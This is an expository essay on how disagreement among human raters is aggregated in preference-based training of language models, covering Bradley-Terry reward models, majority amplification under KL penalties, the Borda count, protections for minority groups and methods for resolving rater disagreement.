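*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a related distinction between three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or community opinion, or exercise authority on the public's behalf over what the model does. The wording of a question can suggest one of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" calls for raters to apply the designers' views, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for evidence. A question about whether the system should be able to produce an answer gives raters a part in making the rule. But an instruction to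 say whether an answer is offensive fits all three roles.

Raters' own preferences can differ from what they think a model should do for everyone, which matters when developers compare raters' choices with rules. OpenAI had participants rank four answers to each prompt by their own preference, then compared those rankings with the ones its Model Spec would produce. Someone may rank a blunt answer first because they enjoy bluntness and still think a model should be tactful with strangers. If the Spec calls for tact, their ranking would differ from the Spec's even though they don't object to the rule.

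Developers can ask raters for factual and practical judgments separately, as Atreja and colleagues did. They found that average ratings of how misleading and harmful an article was predicted fairly well which actions a majority wanted. Following the predictions on whether to label an article would have gone against 23.8% of raters on average, and following the majority's stated wishes would have gone against 23.6%. This suggests that the two kinds of judgment are closely connected, but the same raters gave both, one right after the other, and may have tried to be consistent.

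### Preferring one answer and accepting another

Even a rater who is thinking about what the model should do may prefer A without finding B unacceptable. Suppose 60 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. If 55 of the 60 would also accept B, but only 15 of the 40 would accept A, then choosing B leaves 5 people with an answer they reject, compared with 25 for A. The vote count doesn't capture this difference, because it would still be 60 to 40 if nobody could accept their second choice.

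Chua and colleagues looked for this kind of acceptance in Malaysia, a country with several large ethnic and religious communities. They drew on Malaysian online discussions to write prompts about topics such as language, religion and work, and had three language models answer each one. Twenty Malaysians took part, with a group of three judging the answers to each of 107 prompts. The participants marked each answer as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context and briefly explained why. They could accept all three answers or none.

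In 225 of the 321 sets of judgments (70%), the rater accepted more than one answer. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to a majority of raters. Picking a single winner for each prompt hid much of this support. The answers in position C won only 14 prompts, but a majority of raters accepted them for 73.

Chua and colleagues call the majority-supported answers that didn't win "hidden consensus". The phrase is a little too strong for the 79% figure. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. If each rating had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, around 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. So the figure mainly shows that these raters accepted many answers. It is weak evidence that they shared reasons for accepting particular ones, although their written explanations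 suggest that many had coherent reasons.

A majority vote among three raters can also override one who objects. The winning answers received 286 acceptances, which implies that 73 or 74 of the 107 prompts (roughly 69%) had an answer acceptable to all three raters. For the other prompts, each of the three answers drew an objection from at least one rater, even though only three people had to be satisfied. A new answer might have satisfied all three, but the study didn't test that.

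Twenty people can't represent Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues don't claim they do. The study's more general lesson is that a forced choice records a winner even when the rater would have been happy with either answer. An ordinary reward model still scores the losing answer, but the score reflects how often raters preferred it to others, not whether they found it acceptable.

### Raters who are torn

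The idea of an acceptable set assumes that raters know what they would accept. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They describe people as having several priorities that may conflict, with no settled way of trading them off. For example, someone deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family. If they must choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers, they may have no answer they would stand by.

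Flanigan and Si distinguish this kind of conflict from indifference, which a person might feel about whether the trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. In their model, *s*⁺ is the combined weight of a person's reasons for one option and *s*⁻ the combined weight of their reasons for the other. The person is indifferent if *s*⁺ + *s*⁻ is small, and conflicted if the sum is large but the difference between *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ is small by comparison.

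Suppose a rater's concern for people who need to know the dose has a weight of 0.45, and their concern about overdoses has a weight of 0.40. For two nearly identical recipes, the same rater's weights might be 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference. With the thresholds that Flanigan and Si use in some simulations, the rater is conflicted about the dose and indifferent between the recipes, but a forced choice turns both into ordinary votes.

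People do seem to be torn in this way. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. Eighteen showed indecision at least once, such as by going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard, and eight showed it on at least two of the three choices.

Flanigan and Si then simulated people who had to choose while undecided. Some flipped a coin, others followed only their most important priority, and others favoured whichever candidate was most like themselves. A program that treated all their choices as ordinary noisy preferences misjudged the weights of their priorities by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. It still made good decisions on average, losing less than 3% of the value at stake, but in the worst cases it lost 17% to 39%. Letting the simulated people report indecision usually helped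 the program learn faster. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use that option to avoid thinking.

This makes it risky to treat each vote as a demand. A rater who was torn over whether to state the dose, and voted for the answer that gave it, may be relieved if the developer chooses a cautious middle answer. Another may find every available answer hard to accept. The developer can only tell them apart by asking, and the raters may not be sure themselves.

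### Conflicts that no rater saw

Some preferences concern a model's behaviour as a whole. Someone may want its stories to contain as many female surgeons as male ones, but they can't express this by choosing between two versions of a single story.

Flanigan and Si give an example of how badly this can go wrong. A rule has to give each of two benefits to either Ann or Bob (the names are added here). The person judging the rule wants Ann and Bob to get nearly equal shares, with slightly more for Ann, so the best result is one benefit each. But when asked about either benefit alone, without being told where the other will go, the person leans slightly towards Ann. A program that treats the two questions as independent can explain every answer with the rule "give everything to Ann", which is nearly as far from what the person wanted as a rule can get.

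Their examples are about allocating goods, but preference data have the same form. Each judgment concerns one prompt, and training turns these judgments into a policy for every prompt. As Coyne notes, a reward model can score any possible output, including answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

Raters who agree on every prompt they are shown may therefore disagree about how the model should answer a new one. Suppose they all want the model to tell adults the maximum dose of a painkiller, and to be gentle and careful with users who seem depressed. Some favour stating the dose because adults are entitled to information, and others because it usually prevents accidents. If a user who has mentioned feeling hopeless then asks for the dose, the two groups may want different answers. This disagreement doesn't appear in the rating data, but the reward model will still score one answer above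 the other.

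## What averaging conflicting preferences does

Suppose 25 raters judge the date comparison independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the right date. The majority will be right about 85% of the time. Averaging numerical ratings has a similar effect. If each rating misses the true value by a random error with standard deviation σ, the error in the mean of *n* independent ratings has standard deviation σ/√*n*, so four times as many raters halve the typical error.

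For averaging to cancel out raters' errors, the errors have to be independent. Raters who all skim for swear words or misread the same slang make the same mistakes, and adding more of them doesn't help. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.2, the mean of a million ratings is no more accurate than the mean of five independent ones.

Now suppose the 25 raters judge the length comparison, and 60% of all raters prefer the longer answer. A majority of the panel will again favour the longer answer about 85% of the time, but here that is only the chance that the panel has identified the larger group. There is no correct length, so the raters who prefer short answers haven't made an error that averaging could cancel. Asking more raters gives the developer a better estimate of how people divide, but it doesn't help the developer decide what to do about the division.

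### How 60% of votes becomes 98% of answers

Even an accurate estimate of the division won't necessarily carry over into the model's behaviour. In the last step of training, the model gains by giving answers with high scores and pays a penalty for departing from its starting probabilities. *TODO* (2024), which proposes a way to train on tied comparisons, gives the solution to this problem. Rearranged, it is

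$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the reward model's score, and β is the weight of the penalty. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it disappears when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

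If raters split 60 to 40 between two answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores the majority's answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the odds of the trained model giving the majority's answer are exp(0.405/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model will therefore give that answer about 98% of the time.

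| Penalty weight β | Odds of A against B | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

A weight of 1 reproduces the vote, and a larger one pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities. With a weight of 10, A's share would be about 51%. A weight of 0.1 is realistic, since *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common default for direct preference optimisation, which leads to the same odds without a separate reward model. Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.

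Training enlarges even a tiny majority. At a weight of 0.1, a 51 to 49 split among raters becomes a 60 to 40 split in the model's outputs. The result also depends on the starting model. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of A, training raises A's share to 98% in a model that starts out giving A half the time, but only to about 75% in one that starts out giving A 5% of the time.

These figures are for an ideal case with two possible answers, a perfectly fitted reward model and training that reaches the optimum. Real training will give higher or lower figures. But Halpern and colleagues describe a similar tendency, called preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates a model's answers on a few that score well and amplifies majority views.

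Amplification can be useful when the majority is right about a fact. If the 60 to 40 split is over a date, giving the correct date 98% of the time is much better than giving it 60% of the time. In the length comparison, though, the 40% of raters who prefer short answers get one only 2% of the time. Reproducing the split wouldn't be a general remedy either. A model that stated the maximum dose 60% of the time and refused otherwise would give it to about 94% of people who asked three times, so the refusals would frustrate honest users without stopping the others.

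### Small gains and large losses

Each vote has the same weight, however much the voter has at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Training on users' votes therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money.

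Suppose 80% of the students using the chatbot are high-income, and we could measure how well it serves each student. High-income students score 50 if it leaves out the grants and 49 if it mentions them. Low-income students score 10 if it leaves them out and 30 if it mentions them. Mentioning the grants raises the average score from 42 to 45.2, but 80% of students vote against it. Those votes give a Bradley-Terry gap of ln 4. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, that gap makes the odds against mentioning the grants about a million to one.

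Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's income "hidden context" because it affects the votes but the reward model never receives it. A rater's mood, the day of the week and the instructions the rater was following can also be hidden context. They prove that pooled training still follows the Borda count, the voting rule described earlier, which ranks answers by how often each would beat a random alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit, as it does with the grants.

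They identify one condition under which the two rankings agree. Each person's benefit from an answer differs from that answer's average benefit by some amount. If these differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, pooling ranks the answers by average benefit, except with some unusual distributions. Differences of opinion can then cancel out, as errors do. Pell Grant advice doesn't meet the condition, because students differ far more in how much they gain from it than from most other advice.

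The Borda count also departs from majority rule once there are more than two answers. Suppose the developer adds a medium answer and a very short one to the length comparison:

- 60 raters rank them long, medium, short.
- 40 raters rank them medium, short, long.

The long answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. The medium answer wins only 40% of the time against the long one, but every rater prefers it to the short one, so its average is 70%. Its fitted score is about 0.305 higher than the long answer's, and with a penalty weight of 0.1 the model gives the medium answer about 95% of the time. If the developer left out the short answer, which is nobody's favourite, the model would give the long one 98% of the time.

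This sensitivity matters in practice because developers generate the candidate answers with a language model, which may produce many near-identical versions of one answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that near-duplicates can change the scores that standard training gives to other answers. Their remedy is to give each answer less weight if many others resemble it, but somebody still has to decide which answers count as similar.

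The medium answer may well be the best choice here, since nobody ranks it last. But the rankings don't show how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If the 60 raters would get a benefit of 10 from the long answer and 1 from the medium one, while the other 40 would get 0 from the long answer and 2 from the medium one, the long answer has the higher average benefit, at 6 against 1.4. The majority also prefers the long answer, yet the reward model scores it below the medium one.

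Raters who know how the votes are combined can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 falsely rank the medium answer last, its average falls to 40% and the long answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, though a rater who sees a few scattered pairs would have trouble using this strategy.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what pooling does when raters follow different instructions. They used an Anthropic dataset in which one half records which answers raters found more helpful and the other half which they found more harmless. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into doing something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, and the combined model 25% of the time. The model trained on harmlessness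 preferred it less than 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

Their alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the range makes strong objections count for more. In the better of two versions, this cut the rate to 13% but slightly lowered accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement came from this cautious rule, since using the average of the range raised the rate to 32%. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

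### What two-way votes cannot recover

The developer of the college chatbot couldn't work out the average benefit just by collecting more votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, however many comparisons there are. For example, the students' votes would be the same if the low-income students gained 2 points from hearing about the grants instead of 20, but mentioning the grants would then lower the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms that anonymous preferences don't reveal the average reward, and shows that direct preference optimisation also follows the Borda count.

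The loss can be large. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit a training method achieves in the worst case. The number η measures how reliably people vote for the answer that benefits them more. When η is large, the ratio for ordinary reward-model training without a penalty is at least about η. No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a ratio below about half of η. More reliable voters make the loss larger because someone who always votes for the better answer votes the same way whether it is slightly better or vastly better.

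Two-way votes also can't show whether the raters disagree at all. A 60 to 40 result could come from two firm camps, or from 20 people who firmly prefer A and 80 who have no preference and choose at random, in which case nobody wants B. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a given record of choices reflects lasting differences, answers between A and B that the forced choice hides, or both.

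Letting raters mark a tie as a third option would separate these cases. Two firm camps would split 60 to 40 with no ties, while the mostly indifferent group would return 20 votes for A and 80 ties. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work in which Chidambaram and colleagues argue for this kind of three-way feedback. When groups consistently want different things, two-way labels mix their preferences, and no one can separate them without further information or assumptions.

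Asking each person more than once also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but that two can, under fairly mild assumptions. Suppose a developer asks 100 people about the same pair twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. If they are in two equal camps, all 100 will repeat their answer. If they are all choosing at random, only about 50 will. Developers who collect one label per comparison and discard the rater's identity lose this information.

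### Protecting small groups and strong preferences

Some methods replace the average with a different goal. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives groups of raters separate reward models and trains the language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,]$$

Here *r*_g is group *g*'s score for an answer. In the college example, low-income students are the worst-off group at 10 points. Mentioning the grants raises their score to 30, so the chatbot would mention them.

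This result depends on putting both groups' scores on a common scale. If we added 100 points to every low-income score, those students would have 110 without the grants and 130 with them. The high-income students would then be the worst-off group, and the method would leave the grants out because including them would lower that group's score by one point. Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so they can't establish which scale is right. A developer therefore has to decide how to compare the groups before using the method to protect the worst-off one.

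The method may also give a small group a lot of power. If 1% of raters score almost every answer very low, the model will mostly serve them. That could be right if they are the people a wrong dose would hurt, but not if they just dislike chatbots. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Imai and colleagues keep a single model but try to account for how strongly people feel. In direct preference optimisation, β also sets how sharply choices depend on the difference between two answers, and it is the same for every comparison. MixDPO instead treats it as varying, and learns its distribution during training by minimising

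$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big]$$

Here Δ*r* measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the starting model did.

They tested this on three datasets with two small models, of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Overall performance improved by up to 11.2 points on the larger one. On PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 raters from varied backgrounds, the model also favoured raters' chosen answers more clearly on an average that counted each demographic group equally. The ordinary average, in which bigger groups count for more, did not get worse. That average had hidden how poorly standard training fitted some small groups of raters.

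But the model has no information about how strongly any rater felt. MixDPO uses the same distribution for every comparison, so it can't account for one student's vote for the Pell Grants mattering more than another's vote against them. The formula also gives less weight to a choice that sharply contradicts what the model has learned so far, as though the rater probably didn't care much. Discounting such choices is sensible when they are misclicks, but wrong when they come from low-income students. The PRISM results suggest that the method helps small groups overall, but it isn't guaranteed to help those with the most to lose.

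Developers could instead ask raters how strongly they feel. That has its own difficulty, because one person's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better".

### Five ways to combine the same ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these choices matter in a trained model, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, many of them offensive, on five-point scales. On about 85% of the answers, the raters didn't all give the same rating.

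Ali and colleagues then made five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used each to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| How they handled disagreement | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
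| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

The choice of how to combine ratings, which developers often treat as data cleaning, made a large difference. Switching from the most common rating to the full set of ratings changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's (0.035).

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement makes models safer. The table doesn't quite support this, because averaging did nearly as well, and an averaged rating no longer contains any disagreement. If two people rate an answer 1 and 5, the training set records a 3, just as it would if both had rated it 3. A better explanation may be that the two successful methods used everyone's ratings. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no single most common rating, and Ali and colleagues broke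 ties at random. That would explain why using the most common rating did little better than using one rater's.

The training sets also differed in size. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as averaging did. The unanimous set can have included only about 15% of the answers, so its poor result may be largely due to a lack of data. The comparison between averaging and using the most common rating is fairer, since both give each answer one label.

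The study also suggests that the strength of people's ratings is useful. When Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to agree or disagree, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242. They removed neutral ratings to do this, so part of the difference may again come from having less data.

Low toxicity was also the only outcome they used to compare the five methods. Most people would want less toxicity from these models, which their makers had deliberately left without safety training. The experiment therefore shows which method moves a model furthest towards a fairly widely shared goal. It doesn't show whether the outvoted raters would have been happier with the result, and it would be a mistake to apply its ranking of the methods to the abortion comparison, where people disagree about the direction.

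### An average is not a compromise

Averaging labels doesn't necessarily produce a middle answer. Suppose 60 raters want an answer of 300 words and 40 want one of 50. The mean of their wishes is 200 words, which might suit nearly everybody. But training on their votes between a 300-word answer and a 50-word answer produces a model that nearly always writes 300 words, as the 98% calculation shows. In the example with three lengths, pooling favoured the medium answer only because someone had included it among the candidates.

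An answer can be of medium length, but it isn't clear what would be halfway between stating a dose and refusing to state it. A model could refuse half the time, or it could name the medicine's strength and leave out how many tablets are safe. A worried parent would find either approach useless, and a rater who wanted a refusal would object that the model had still revealed too much. Many raters might accept the packet maximum with a warning, as suggested earlier, but somebody has to think of that answer and ask them about it, because it can't be calculated from the original votes.

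Even when preferences fall on a scale, people may not like its middle. If the 40 raters stop reading after 100 words, the 200-word answer serves them almost as badly as the 300-word one.

### When averaging is defensible

Averaging is easiest to defend when raters are trying to answer the same question and make independent mistakes. When they want different things, it can still be a reasonable way to run a model that answers millions of prompts, provided that:

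- being outvoted costs people little, and about as much on one side as on the other;
- the same people aren't outvoted on prompt after prompt;
- the raters are reasonably similar to the people the model will affect; and
- the developer checks what the trained model does, since a narrow majority in the data can become near-unanimity in its answers.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 raters split 60 to 40 on each of ten prompts. If their views on one prompt are unrelated to their views on the others, each rater can expect to be in the majority on six. But the same 40 raters could instead be in the minority on all ten. The vote totals are identical in both cases, so a developer can distinguish them only by recording how each rater voted.

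Disputes over length often meet these conditions. The dose comparison fails the first because a wrong answer could kill someone. The abortion comparison probably fails the second, since people's views on abortion tend to correlate with their views on related questions.

A more basic objection is that every rule for combining votes is a choice of values. With the three lengths and the benefits given earlier, the long answer wins if we count head-to-head victories or average the benefits, but the medium answer wins under the Borda count or a rule that protects the worst-off group. Halpern and colleagues give a simpler case in which one answer gives everybody a benefit of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's benefits instead of adding them favours the first answer, because this penalises inequality.

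This objection is correct, and a developer can't escape it by declining to choose, since ordinary training will then apply the Borda count. Some faults in a training method, however, are not matters of values. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that some simple reward models can score one answer above another even though every rater preferred the other, because the model has to fit all its comparisons with one limited set of parameters. No theory of fairness supports that result. The choice between the long and the medium answer does depend on values, since each is right on some view of what the raters are owed, and the developer can't determine from their votes which view to take.

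## Ways of resolving disagreement and how well they work

A developer can try to get raters to agree, or can choose what the model will do despite their disagreement, instead of averaging their conflicting votes. Which procedure works depends on why the raters disagree. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, say that people who are unsure of a fact need to investigate it, people with competing proposals need to deliberate, and people whose interests conflict may need to negotiate.

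### Clarifying the prompt

Rewording an ambiguous text can remove nearly all the disagreement about it. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs. The task is to say whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous, and linguistics students wrote a clearer version for each possible reading.

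Nine crowdworkers labelled each ambiguous pair of sentences and later labelled the clearer versions. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.12 on the ambiguous pairs to 0.67 on the clearer ones. For example, they split five to four over whether "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple". When the first sentence was reworded to make clear that the two were married to each other, all nine saw a contradiction.

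These workers had never really been in opposing camps. On average, 93.7% of them accepted every genuine reading of a sentence as possible, so most of the original split came from having to pick one label. (They were fairly lenient, since they also accepted 46.7% of the decoy readings.)

AmbiEnt shows how much clarification helps when ambiguity is already known to be the problem. But in *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the disagreements they coded to underspecified prompts. The clearer versions also don't reveal which meaning the writer intended. A model can ask the user, but a rater looking at a stored prompt usually can't.

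Some projects remove unclear prompts instead. The guidelines for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, require raters to reject an example if the instruction is unclear, needs specialised knowledge or would take more than 15 minutes to fact-check, or if either answer is a refusal. These rules make the remaining judgments more reliable, but they would exclude the dose comparison.

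### Clarifying the rubric

Raters agree quite well when they judge one narrow requirement at a time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of raters judged whether each of 180 AI answers violated a particular written requirement, and they agreed on 86.7% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.73. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) reports average agreement of 89.8% among three raters who each made 1,152 judgments about whether an answer met a specific criterion.

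By contrast, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation and found an average kappa of 0.33. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The tasks and raters were different, and five people are less likely than two to be unanimous, so narrow criteria may explain only part of the difference in agreement.

Narrow criteria can also leave a disagreement for whoever chooses the criteria and their weights to settle. For example, two raters may agree that an answer states the maximum dose and warns about overdoses, but still disagree about whether the model should have answered.

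Even a narrow criterion can require taste or local knowledge. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) compared the judgments of someone who had run workshops with the communities concerned and someone who had not. The two often disagreed on questions such as whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative". More examples from people who use guide canes might help, if those people agree with each other.

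Raters can also fix a rubric together. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged 120 records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had followed its policy document. They met once and decided to count a case as compliant if the final result complied, even if the agent had made and corrected mistakes along the way. Each then judged the cases again alone. Both now called more cases compliant, which also raised the agreement expected by chance.

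Their criterion is reasonable, but so is the stricter one that an agent should never break the policy, even briefly. A rubric meeting like this removes confusion about what to measure by choosing one criterion. Either criterion would probably have improved agreement, so higher agreement afterwards doesn't show that the choice was right.

### Adding context

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tried to choose a remedy for each item according to what was wrong with it. Their raters marked a range of acceptable scores on a scale instead of a single score. Wide ranges meant that the item was ambiguous. Ranges that overlapped less than expected meant that raters disagreed. For rater *i*, whose range runs from *l*ᵢ to *u*ᵢ on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with rater *j* is

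$$\frac{\text{length of the overlap}}{u_i - l_i} - (u_j - l_j)$$

The last term is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose Ann marks 0.2 to 0.4 and Bob marks 0.3 to 0.7. Bob's range covers half of Ann's, and a randomly placed range of that width would cover about 0.4 of it, so Ann's agreement with Bob is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A range is a kind of acceptable set, so this method collects some of the information that ordinary preference data lack. Here it shows that Ann and Bob would both accept 0.35, even though they would give different single scores.

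Chen and Zhang tried two ways of resolving disagreement among raters, who scored 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. The first was to add context. Word pairs came with a sentence using each word, and Wikipedia comments came with the comment that the writer was replying to. The second was to have a separate group of crowdworkers discuss their disagreements in twos and threes and write a guideline for each item. New raters, 25 for each version of each task, then scored the items with the context or the guidelines.

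| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ambiguity from context, most ambiguous tenth | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Fall in disagreement from guidelines, most disputed tenth | 22.2% | 11.2% |

A tenth of 50 items is only five. Items chosen for their extreme scores also tend to get less extreme scores when new people rate them, even if nothing else has changed. But context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

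The remedies did much less when used on every item. Guidelines made no significant difference. Context raised average disagreement by 2.06% on word pairs and 3.54% on comments, but neither rise was significant by the researchers' standard. Chen and Zhang then simulated giving each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but again not significantly. The results support treating the worst cases, but they don't show that sorting items this way is worthwhile across a dataset.

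Context sometimes creates disagreement. If the user in the dose comparison adds that she is a nurse, some raters will drop their objection, while others will ask whether the model should believe her.

### Discussion among raters

*Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) studied when discussion resolves disagreement, with 316 crowdworkers recruited for two tasks. In the more subjective task, workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. In the more objective one, they used a supplied definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a place.

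Workers first judged ten texts alone. The researchers then put the workers in groups of three, with one person disagreeing with the other two. Each group discussed the text in writing, under pseudonyms, in two rounds an hour apart. Afterwards everyone voted privately, and could answer "irresolvable" instead of choosing a label. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. Some workers dropped out, leaving 206 groups of three and 102 pairs.

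Sarcasm cases were slightly more likely to end in agreement than cases from the other task, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected sarcasm to be harder to resolve because it is subjective. The workers' own explanations of a disagreement were a better predictor of whether it would be resolved than the type of task was. If everyone in a group thought the case depended on personal taste, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth of what they were if nobody did. The odds were less than a quarter as high if everyone blamed a vague definition, and similarly low if everyone blamed contradictory evidence in the text.

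This suggests that developers should ask raters why they disagree instead of labelling a whole task subjective. One worker labelling sarcasm changed their answer after rereading a review and realising that it was all a joke. A second look can fix this kind of mistake. But the workers gave their explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree on it.

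The odds of resolving a case were about twice as high for pairs as for groups of three. Groups were also more likely to agree if one member wrote much more than another. This may be because talkative people wear others down, or because the person who had noticed the decisive detail had more to say. The second possibility would better explain why, on the objective task, these unequal groups were also more likely to agree on the correct answer.

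Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 objective cases for which the researchers had correct answers. Workers who discussed the cases scored significantly higher than both workers who only reconsidered their answers and workers who saw that others disagreed but couldn't talk to them. Those two comparison groups started with only 24 and 26 people, but the result fits the idea that workers learned from each other's reasons. Discussion couldn't supply knowledge that nobody in the group had. When groups thought a case needed expertise and still reached agreement, they were more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

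### Persuasion, pressure and fatigue

The main objection to discussion is that raters may agree because they feel outnumbered or want to finish. Schaekermann and colleagues cite a study in which people's opinions converged for reasons ranging from genuine consensus to appeasement. They also cite a study which found that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict were more confident in it, so asking people how confident they are won't distinguish consensus from appeasement.

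Schaekermann and colleagues used private votes and an "irresolvable" option, both of which made it easier for raters to keep disagreeing. They also tested for groupthink by counting how often groups of three adopted their original majority's view. The groups did so about half the time, and the researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink.

The test is weaker than it sounds, because "did not" includes groups that never agreed. If nearly all of those groups stayed divided, then when discussion did produce agreement, the lone dissenter nearly always gave way. A count of how often one person persuaded the other two would be more useful. Even that count would need careful interpretation on the objective task, because two people are more likely than one to have been right at the start.

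The pay also gave workers some reason to conform. They earned $1 for each stage and could earn a $0.50 bonus for every case in which the whole group voted for the expert answer. Unsure workers could improve their chance of a bonus by voting the way they expected the others to vote.

Better evidence would come from tests on which persuasion, pressure and fatigue should produce different results:

| Test | Persuasion | Pressure | Fatigue |
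|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each rater again, alone, a week later | Most keep the new view | Many go back to the old one | Many go back to the old one |
| Give each rater similar new cases | They apply the new reason | They judge as before | They judge as before |
| Change the order of the cases | Little effect | Little effect | More agreement late in the session |
| Have a lone or junior rater present the better argument | It often wins | It usually loses | The most stubborn person wins |

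A test like this needs a comparison group that answers twice without discussion, because raters' answers can change anyway, as the students' did in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. If raters who discussed a case returned to their first answer no more often than the comparison group changed theirs, there would be little sign of pressure.

Chen and Zhang's design avoids part of the problem. The people who used the guidelines had not been in the chat-room discussions that produced them, so nobody there could have pressed them to agree. But they may have followed the guidelines without being persuaded by them. Under one guideline, for example, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic, and a rater could apply that rule faithfully while disagreeing with it.

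Persuasion can also lead people to the wrong answer. A developer can check whether this happened on the date comparison. On the abortion comparison, a lasting, private change of mind would be good evidence that a rater had been persuaded, but not that the argument should have persuaded them.

### Asking an expert

An expert can resolve disagreements that come from missing knowledge, such as those about whether a mathematical method works. Many projects try discussion first. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, two annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher in the science of learning settled any that remained.

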